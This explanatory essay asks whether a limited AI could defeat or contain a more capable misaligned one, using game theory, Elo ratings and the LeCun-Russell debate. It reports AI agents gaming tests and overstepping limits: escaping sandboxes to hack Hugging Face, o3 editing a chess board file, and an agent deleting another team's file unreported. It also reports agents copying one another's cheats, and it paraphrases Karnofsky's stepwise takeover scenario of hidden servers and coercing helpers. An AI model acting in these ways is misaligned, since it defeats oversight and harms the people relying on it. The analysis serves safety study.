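# Can a bounded AI system prevail against a more capable system with a different objective?

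## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People may one day face an AI system that is more capable than they are and has a different goal. One of several ideas from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is to set a second AI system against it. The second system might have less computing power than the first, know only one task, or act only within limits that people set. It is far from obvious that a system with such limits could win, but weaker players do compete successfully with stronger ones in some games, so defeat may not be inevitable.

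The question came up in public in 2019. On 26 September, *Scientific American* published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay in which Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, joined them in an argument in the comments on Facebook. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the text, and The Next Web covered the exchange that October in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019). LeCun held that a second machine, built solely to neutralise a dangerous one, would win every time if the two had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell called Zador's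 version, a force of armed "protector robots", "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell's objection to be that such robots would carry weapons and could have the wrong goals themselves, and added that nobody could yet be sure of getting the goals right.

LeCun still has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Bengio has become more worried. In 2019 he thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to handle the problem, but a November 2026 CBS News article took its headline, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, from his warning.

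In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout called the 2019 debate "really, really confused" and blamed its lack of formal grounding. Part of the problem was that participants relied heavily on words such as "intelligent", "powerful" and "win" without defining them.

### Objectives, capability and resources

A system's objective is the outcome it aims at, according to the best explanation of its choices. A system can have an objective without having feelings or wishes. A chess program's objective is checkmate because its moves make sense as attempts at checkmate, whatever happens inside the program. LeCun and Zador similarly argued in their essay that intelligence supplies the means of reaching a goal but does not determine the goal. A system can therefore be very good at achieving an objective that nobody wanted.

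Many systems pursue a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want but only partly matches it. The debaters' example was Facebook's feed. Clicks are easy to count, and people often click on what interests them, but they also click on misleading headlines, so a system that maximises clicks will spread clickbait. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary maintenance and as evidence that people can correct a bad objective. Russell drew the opposite lesson, that competent engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both have a point, but the correction worked because Facebook's engineers could still change the system, and the dispute is about systems that could prevent such a change.

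Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many kinds of task. This follows the definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks their definition among those closest to a consensus. Because capability is measured across many kinds of task, a system can be more capable than a rival overall and still do worse at a particular task. LeCun's hope for a specialised defender depends on that possibility.

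Resources are what a system has to work with, such as computing power, money, machines and access to people. Russell separated resources from capability when he wrote that Facebook's platform "is not super-smart but it is super-powerful", since it connects with billions of people for hours every day. A brilliant program on a laptop with no network connection, by contrast, has capability but hardly any resources. Computing power complicates the distinction a little, because a system can often use more of it to perform better, but two programs on identical computers may still differ enormously in skill.

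The distinction matters for LeCun's claim because it assumes equal resources. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reproduces a comment in which he gave the defending system "access to the same amount of resources" as the dangerous one and concluded that the defender would almost certainly succeed. The claim doesn't cover a rival that has already gathered more computers, money or human helpers than the defender.

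In a strategic contest, two sides want different outcomes and each side's best action depends on what the other does. For example, a burglar's best hour to break in depends on the night guard's rounds, and the guard's best rounds depend on when the burglar is likely to come. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road must also anticipate each other, but they face a coordination problem rather than a contest because both want to pass safely. An AI system whose objective differs from people's is in a contest with them only where pursuing one objective interferes with pursuing the other.

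### Four senses of "bounded"

A bounded system is a system with a limit, and at least four kinds of limit go by that name.

The limit may be on computing power, as with a chess program that runs on a phone and has one second for each move. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics, who has complete information and perfect foresight, with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difference with someone who must bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory of rational choice, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize, whereas a sensible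 bettor would guess. Every physical system is bounded in this way, including the more capable one, so the two systems' computing power differs only in degree. LeCun noted in 2019 that heat limits how much computation fits into a given volume and that the speed of light delays communication.

A program that can only screen card payments for fraud has a narrow scope, even if it runs on a warehouse full of computers. LeCun's second machine would also have a narrow scope, since its only purpose would be to disable the first.

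A system may also have a short planning horizon. For example, a coding assistant that fixes one fault and stops has no plans for next month. LeCun relied on this kind of limit when he argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee loses its reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee.

Finally, people may limit what a system has permission to do, as when an email assistant can draft letters but must wait for a person to press "send". Such limits do not reduce the system's capability, and they last only as long as something enforces them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running software, but LeCun told Forlini that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable". Perhaps they are,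 but in this case the sandboxes did not enforce the limit. Limits on permission also put the side that respects them at a disadvantage, because a defender that must wait for human approval before each step gives its rival time.

These limits vary independently, so a result about one may not apply to another. For example, a proof that a program with little computing power can match stronger opponents in some game does not establish whether an assistant with a short planning horizon can help people against a rival that plans years ahead.

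### Four ways of prevailing

A system can prevail over a rival by defeating it, which means disabling it or removing its means to act. It can contain the rival, keeping it within set limits while it continues to run. It can check the rival's work, finding errors or sabotage so that people can reject the bad parts. Or the two can reach a settlement on terms that each prefers to continued conflict.

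A system can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose a very capable system writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, in which every step must follow from a short list of rules. A small program with no mathematical talent can check each step and reject the proof at the first one that breaks a rule. If the program has no bugs, it will never accept an invalid proof, however capable the system that wrote it. The program therefore succeeds as a checker against a system that is far more capable in almost every respect. But if that system starts copying itself onto other computers, the program can neither detect nor stop this, so it fails completely as a container.

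A victory over an AI system may also leave people without what they wanted. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control over a machine is at most a means. They compare it to the position of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. If a defending system stopped its rival by shutting down the electricity grid, the people who depended on the grid would still lose control of much that they care about. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control in this sense through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

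They also list the requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The parts of the system must work toward roughly the same goals. The system must also have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which is known in cybernetics as requisite variety. This last requirement is probably the hardest to meet against a more capable rival because the rival, unlike the weather or a worn machine part, can invent new obstacles.

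Failure here would mean losing control of AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Bengio, under which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The difference between costly and impossible matters here because a costly recovery still counts as correction. Even the cases where recovery is impossible need not end in extinction; they include a lasting marginalisation of humanity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about what combination and level of capabilities a system would need to cause such a loss of control.

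### Zero-sum games and the security level

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on the choices of others, provides a precise way to state what a weaker player can guarantee. Its simplest case is the zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the two players' scores always add to zero.

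A player's security level is the payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. To find it, take each of the player's strategies in turn and work out the worst result that any opponent could inflict on it. Then pick the strategy whose worst result is best. In symbols, if u(s, t) is the player's payoff when the player uses strategy s and the opponent uses strategy t, the security level is

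max over s of ( min over t of u(s, t) ).

In noughts and crosses, each player's security level is 0, because each has a strategy that never does worse than a draw. A child can learn this strategy, which is to complete a line when possible, otherwise to block any line the opponent is about to complete, and otherwise to avoid any move that would let the opponent create two threats at once. No opponent can beat a child who plays this way, not even a machine that has analysed every possible game, because the minimum in the formula is already taken over everything an opponent could do on the board.

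The guarantee depends on the game being small enough for the child to know a complete strategy, and on the opponent being able to act only by placing marks on the grid. Real conflicts seldom meet these conditions. An opponent who could distract the child or change the rules halfway through would be playing a larger game with a different security level. A guarantee may also be worthless, because a player whose security level is −1 cannot be sure of anything better than a loss.

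In a zero-sum game, the two sides cannot both gain from a settlement, because any outcome that is better for one is worse for the other by the same amount. Most conflicts are not zero-sum. Two firms in a lawsuit want different verdicts, but both must pay their lawyers until the case ends, so some settlement may well be better for both than a trial.

### Putting a number on a skill gap

Chess is far too large for anyone to memorise a complete strategy, so the result depends on skill. Chess organisations measure skill with the Elo rating, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out the formula that US Chess uses:

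p = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent − self)/400))

Here "self" and "opponent" are the two players' ratings, and p is the expected score per game, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. For the lower-rated player, p works out as follows.

| Rating gap | Calculation | Expected score of the weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/(1 + 10^0) = 1/2 | 50% |
| 200 | 1/(1 + 10^0.5) = 1/4.16 | 24.0% |
| 400 | 1/(1 + 10^1) = 1/11 | 9.1% |
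| 800 | 1/(1 + 10^2) = 1/101 | 0.99% |

The 400 in the Elo formula is a convention. According to course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 rating points as the width of one class of players, and Elo wanted a gap of that size to give the stronger player about 75% of the points scored in their games. With 400 in the formula, the stronger player's expected share is 76%.

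An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the probability of winning. A player rated 400 points lower than the opponent might earn the predicted 9.1 points in 100 games by winning about nine and losing the rest, or by drawing about eighteen and winning none. The second record is twice as good for someone who needs only to avoid defeat. Draws are common between equally rated strong players, ending 35% to 55% of their games, according to Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*.

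Berg also compared the formula with about 2.1 million games between people rated 2,000 or higher. It was largely accurate, but lower-rated players did somewhat better than it predicts. For a player rated 2,400 with the white pieces against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2,872, the formula gives an expected score of about 6%, while Berg's fitted model gives about 15%. Part of the difference comes from the advantage of moving first, and Berg warns that the estimate is less reliable for a player as exceptional as Carlsen. In nearly 100,000 games between chess engines rated above 2,900, the weaker engines did worse than the formula predicts. Neither set included games between people and engines, which would have been closer to the case of people facing a more capable AI.

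## The argument that the more capable system wins

When two chess players are 800 rating points apart, it is easy to predict who will win a match, but not which moves they will play. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reason about AI in the same way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think it is easy to foresee that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would defeat humanity, even though nobody can foresee how. They compare this to an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which anyone can predict will melt, though nobody can work out where each molecule will go.

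Russell made a similar argument in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that people don't need to know how a future system will get better at achieving its objective to see that its improvement would be a problem. In remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, he said that giving a machine more intelligent than people the wrong objective is like starting a chess match against it, and that "we wouldn't win that chess match".

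Predictions like these need some basis other than the moves. The chess prediction rests on a long record of games in which both sides started with the same pieces and followed the same rules, and the ice cube prediction rests on the physics of heat. There is no record of conflicts between people and a superintelligence, so the prediction that the superintelligence would win has to rest on an argument.

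### The five premises

The argument is old. Alan Turing told a Manchester audience in 1951 that people should at some stage expect "the machines to take control", as Russell (2022) recalls in *If We Succeed*. The fullest modern versions are in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They differ in emphasis, but their shared reasoning fits into five premises:

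1. The system's objective differs from ours.
2. Pursuing that objective well gives the system reason to resist correction and to take resources.
3. The system's capability carries over to the domains that decide a real conflict, such as hacking, persuasion and military technology.
4. The world leaves room for much better play than ours.
5. No starting advantage of ours is large enough to make up for the difference.

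If all five premises are true, people lose. The argument needs every premise, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% each, the figure is about 77%. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of the conclusion for a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. Russell thinks the danger comes from one way of designing AI and that a different design could avoid it.

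People could still be in danger even if one of the argument's premises is false. If a government or a criminal ordered an AI system to attack, the attack would not depend on the system having its own reasons to resist correction.

### Why the objective would differ

Bostrom supports the first premise with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), based on *Human Compatible*, illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that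 the program might understand this perfectly well but would not treat the trouble as a problem if its objective left it out.

LeCun and Zador also think that intelligence does not determine goals. The dispute is therefore about whether people can supply the right goal. Russell doubts that they can, mainly because people care about many things and can write down only some of them. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) points out that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program schedules delivery drivers to deliver as many parcels as possible. Any rest break reduces deliveries, and the objective gives rest no value, so the program's best schedule has no breaks.

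The word "often" is important. The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that the claim is likely true when a system pushes some variable to an unusual value, but less clear when the system only has to reach a plausible one. A scheduler that could easily deliver its required 100 parcels a day might leave the breaks alone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized the idea as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes some of the attributes but omits at least one.

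Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can total at most 100, a limit that stands for users' finite attention. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two. Suppose that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

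| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so designers who checked early would conclude that the system worked. After that, each further gain in the proxy lowers the true value, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

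The loss in this example is small because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The theorem shows how much larger the loss can be. Suppose well-being can keep falling, and each extra unit of revenue lowers it by twice as much as the one before, first by 1 unit, then by 2, then by 4. Ten extra units of revenue then lower well-being by 1,023 units.

In symbols, let U(s) be the true value of a state of the world s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that resources permit that state. The theorem's main condition is that, for every number u, the set

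{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. In plain terms, if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under this condition, a robot that fully optimises any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the true value below any level one cares to name, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also proved the converse, that without the condition there is no such guarantee of harm.

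The result covers a robot that optimises without limit and never receives a new objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if people regularly update the proxy. Updating is certain to help only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Without such assumptions, people's security level, the most they can guarantee themselves, is zero gain, which they get by switching the robot off at once. For updating to work, the robot must also not interfere with it, and the argument's second premise gives a reason to expect that it would.

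Today's language models do not fit the model neatly, because their developers do not write out a complete objective for them to maximise forever. Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise differently, by arguing that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will aim at in new situations.

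Tests of current AI agents show how often they depart from what people asked for. A system is reward hacking when it exploits a flaw in how people score its work instead of doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures reward hacking in 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November, cheated in 8.0%.

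The UK government's AI Security Institute checked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, meaning leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. Its automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models in the study cheated, and when the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

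These results support a weak form of the first premise. Developers do not reliably get the behaviour they want, and even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases in a million similar tasks. But a model that deletes the wrong file to finish a job need not have any lasting objective that conflicts with people's. The wide range of rates is also evidence that developers can greatly reduce the problem, since the model with the lowest rate is one of the most capable. That model may cheat less partly because it recognises tests, which would make its low rate less reassuring.

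### Reasons to resist correction and take resources

Russell's best-known example is a robot that fetches coffee. He sets out the logic in lecture slides: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable its off-switch. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he credits the general point to Steve Omohundro, who observed in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve themselves even without a survival instinct.

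The logic is easy to check with numbers. Say that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else is worth anything. There is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and it can disable the switch at no cost. Its expected rewards are:

- leave the switch alone: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- disable the switch: 1

The best plan is to disable the switch, because 1 is more than 0.99. This would be true even if the chance of being switched off were one in a billion. Russell said that this "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation".

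LeCun addressed it by changing the objective. He wrote that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and he compared such terms to the brakes on a car. If the robot loses 0.02 for disabling the switch, disabling it yields 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. That is less than the 0.99 the robot can expect from leaving the switch alone, so it leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 0.01 has this effect. More generally, if a task is worth V and the chance of a shutdown is p, the penalty must be more than p × V.

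Under that formula, a penalty that is large enough for one task may be too small for another. If the same robot took on a task worth 1,000, with the same 1% chance of a shutdown, the penalty would have to exceed 10. A designer can deal with this by choosing an enormous penalty, but it is harder to decide which actions to penalise. If the penalty for disabling the switch is 1,000, but the robot loses only 0.001 by locking the kitchen door with its owner outside, then on a task worth 1 it expects 0.999 if it locks the door and 0.99 if it doesn't, so it locks it. The designer can add a penalty for locking doors, but the robot could also hide, talk its owner out of the shutdown or have another machine fetch the coffee. In the 2019 debate, Richard Mallah said that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. This is the same problem as in the recommendation example, because a list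 of penalties is also an incomplete description of what people want.

LeCun said that designers must be able to add new terms to a machine's objective when unforeseen problems appear, as legislatures amend laws, and that this would be easier with machines because people can modify them directly. Russell's counterexample was fossil-fuel companies, which he described as maximisers of a fixed objective. He said they foresaw global warming decades ago and then ran a campaign that outwitted the rest of humanity. LeCun conceded that attempts to correct corporations and governments occasionally fail, but he considered it unlikely that anyone would accidentally build a system both dangerous enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify.

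Zador offered a different reply, which was that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation. This too can go into the calculation. Suppose that people notice an attempt to disable the switch with probability q, and that they then destroy the robot before it gets the coffee. The attempt yields 1 − q, so it is worthwhile only if q is below 1%. A clumsy robot would do better to leave the switch alone. A robot that could almost always avoid detection would not, so Zador's deterrent weakens as capability grows. (Whether a capable system would in fact choose to fight is a separate question.)

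Russell's own solution is to replace the robot's fixed objective with the task of satisfying people's preferences, which it does not fully know and must learn from their behaviour. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its owner wants the coffee, making it worth 1 to fetch, and a 10% chance that the coffee would do harm, making it worth −5. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone, and its owner uses it only when the coffee would do harm, it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the switch is now valuable to the robot. This works only as long as the robot remains uncertain and believes that its owner will use the switch sensibly. Even so, it shows that the second premise is not true of every possible AI system.

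The argument about resources has the same structure. Elliot Olds, a commenter in the 2019 debate, gave the example of an AI that has to make as much money as possible on the stock market. More power would help it do this, as it would with almost any ambitious task.

LeCun's 2019 objection that essentially no AI system was autonomous is no longer true. He argued that systems learned in advance and then carried out a task with no way to depart from it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Nobody had given them the objective of escaping their sandboxes or accessing another company's computers, but both were useful steps toward a good score.

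### From general capability to winning a conflict

The third premise is that a system with high general capability would also be good at enough of the abilities that matter most in a conflict. The argument needs this premise because a system can be brilliant at mathematics but useless in a war. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists these abilities and calls them "cognitive superpowers". They include improving AI itself, hacking, manipulating people, planning, making money and inventing weapons.

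Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people do, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. The example shows that a species can dominate another without being better at everything, but it doesn't show which abilities are enough.

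There is now strong evidence that general progress in AI carries over to hacking, a skill that would matter in a conflict. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on an imitation company network called Zero Energy. Researchers reviewed the network's design for security and did not plant any route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three are general-purpose models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

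Models that succeed at hacking are not necessarily good at the other skills on Bostrom's list, such as manipulating people. But to win a conflict, a system might need to persuade only a few helpers rather than a whole population.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that superpowers are unnecessary. Systems with roughly human abilities could win if there were enough of them. He based his calculation on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much computing power human-level AI would require. Karnofsky assumed that the first such system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for

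10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for one year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky expected the number to grow from there, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways to run on less computing power.

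Figures for a real model give a much smaller number. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. Running the model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the same amount of computation could produce about 47 trillion tokens. At ten tokens per second, that is enough to run about 150,000 copies for a year, or one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Llama 3 was far from human-level, and a human-level system might well take much more training, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the inputs. A group of 150,000 tireless experts would be like a very large company. It would have to grow before it could rival humanity in numbers, which would give people time to respond.

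Karnofsky's argument also assumes that the copies would work together against people. To the objection that many companies and governments will have their own AI systems, which will keep one another in check, he replied that this balance of power does not help if the systems all side with each other. Nobody has shown that they would, but there is evidence that bad behaviour can spread among them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents that rarely cheated alone saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% of them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying a neighbour's shortcut is much easier than planning a joint revolt, but people who rely on some AI systems to guard against others cannot assume that the guarding systems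 will fail independently.

### Room for better play

The fourth premise is that people perform far below the best possible standard in the real world. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, greater intelligence gives no advantage against a competent child, because the child already plays perfectly.

The usual evidence is that chess and Go programs surpassed the best human players by a wide margin, even though people had studied both games for centuries. Russell compares switching off a superintelligent machine with beating the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares", which would work if anyone could do it, but nobody can.

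Chess is a poor model of a real conflict, however, because both sides start with equal armies, see the whole board and must keep playing until the game ends. In handicap games, even a champion can lose despite starting from a much better position. In a real conflict, a player also can't be sure that an opponent will obey the rules. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than they were. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, and in 88% of its runs it hacked the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board.

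The experiment supports the claim that a general system can find moves its opponent never considered, because Stockfish's skill at chess did not protect the file. But o3 won despite being the weaker chess player. A side that is worse at the main contest can therefore sometimes win by moving to another one, and people facing a superintelligence could try the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that people would be in Stockfish's position, beaten by a move they had not guarded against.

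Russell also compares people with gorillas. As You On AI's *Stuart Russell* summarises it, the ancestors of the two species separated about ten million years ago, and the gorillas' future now depends on human decisions. Russell asks why people should expect to do any better after creating something more intelligent than themselves. Unlike chess, the contest between people and gorillas is over land and survival, with no agreed rules. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but that has not saved them. They also could not have predicted rifles or logging, which shows how a side can lose to moves it cannot imagine.

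The comparison is weaker in other respects. People build AI systems, choose their training and run them in data centres that can be switched off, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. An unarmed person alone would also lose a fight with a gorilla. People came to dominate because they had language and many generations in which to accumulate tools and knowledge. The gorilla's fate is therefore good evidence that a more capable species can win given time and freedom to act, but much weaker evidence that a new AI system would win while people are watching it.

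The fourth premise requires only that a system can perform much better than people, even if it remains far from the best possible performance. Some critics say that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much, and it is true that no amount of intelligence would yield an accurate weather forecast for a day next year. But a system can dominate without being perfect. Chess engines still make mistakes, which is why newer engines can beat them, but they beat people anyway. People overpowered gorillas without a perfect understanding of the world. In computer security, at least, there seems to be room for a system to do much better than people. The designers of Zero Energy had reviewed their own network, and a machine still found ways into it.

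### Whether a head start is enough

People would begin the conflict owning nearly everything, including the power stations, the factories, the weapons and the computers on which the AI runs. LeCun argued in 2019 that even the most intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that the attacker need not be clever, since even a virus, which is "infinitely less intelligent" than its victim, can be deadly. A virus can kill people because it reproduces inside them and because they often fail to notice it in time. A person attacking a data centre has neither advantage, although cutting the power does not take much skill either.

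In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for hostile AI systems by unplugging servers, but he describes how the systems might get around this. They would behave well while companies installed more and more of them. Meanwhile they would look for a safe base, perhaps by paying or threatening people to rent servers for them, or by using a company's computers while making them appear to do their normal work. From there they could earn money, buy equipment and develop weapons. They would come into the open only once attacking the base would do too much damage or come too late. He expects some warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly when they see a chance to win.

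Each step in this story is possible, and the hacking results make some of them more plausible than they were in 2022. But describing one way to lose does not establish the fifth premise, that no advantage would be enough. The plan could fail if a helper went to the police, a bank froze an account, or an engineer wondered why a server was using so much electricity. A more capable system would handle such problems better, but nobody has measured how much capability it takes to make up for a given shortage of money, machines and allies. Of the five premises, the fifth has the least direct evidence.

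People also partly determine how large the advantage is. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and eventually to let it operate large numbers of robots and weapons. People would then have given away much of their head start before any conflict began. He does not think caution by most developers would remove the danger, because anyone who could rent enough computers could still run many copies of an AI system. He describes this situation with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". But a system that had to steal its first server would start from a much weaker position than one that already ran factories.

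## What game theory proves about limited players facing stronger ones

Nobody can test how much a head start is worth in a war between people and a superintelligence, but game theorists have proved results about a smaller problem. In this problem, a player with little memory repeatedly plays the same simple game against a player with far more memory or no memory limit. The stronger player does very well in some of these games, but in others the weaker player comes out ahead because its opponent is clever.

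### A player with a fixed number of states

Repeating a simple game makes it enormously complicated, because a plan must specify a move after every possible sequence of earlier moves. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman considers 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other. Writing down the number of possible plans would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

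No real player can choose freely among so many plans, so theorists often model a limited player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine starts in one of these states. One rule gives its move in each state, and another gives its next state based on the current state and the opponent's latest move. The machine's size is its number of states.

A shop that gives a customer credit until the first unpaid bill, and demands cash from then on, works like a machine with two states, "credit" and "cash". The machine starts in the credit state and stays there as long as the customer pays each bill. An unpaid bill moves it to the cash state, which it never leaves. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath 1991; journal version 1993) uses a machine with this structure as its example. The machine's two states can record only whether the customer has ever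 failed to pay.

This model limits computing power, specifically memory. Ben-Porath separates the complexity of a strategy from the difficulty of choosing it, and limits only the first. The weaker side can therefore put as much time and thought as it likes into choosing a strategy, but the strategy must be simple enough to run on limited memory.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, the stronger player wins 1 from the weaker, and if they differ, the weaker wins 1 from the stronger.

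The weaker side might use a two-state machine that starts with heads and switches between heads and tails after every loss. An opponent who knows the design can win every round by showing heads first and then alternating, because each loss makes the machine switch.

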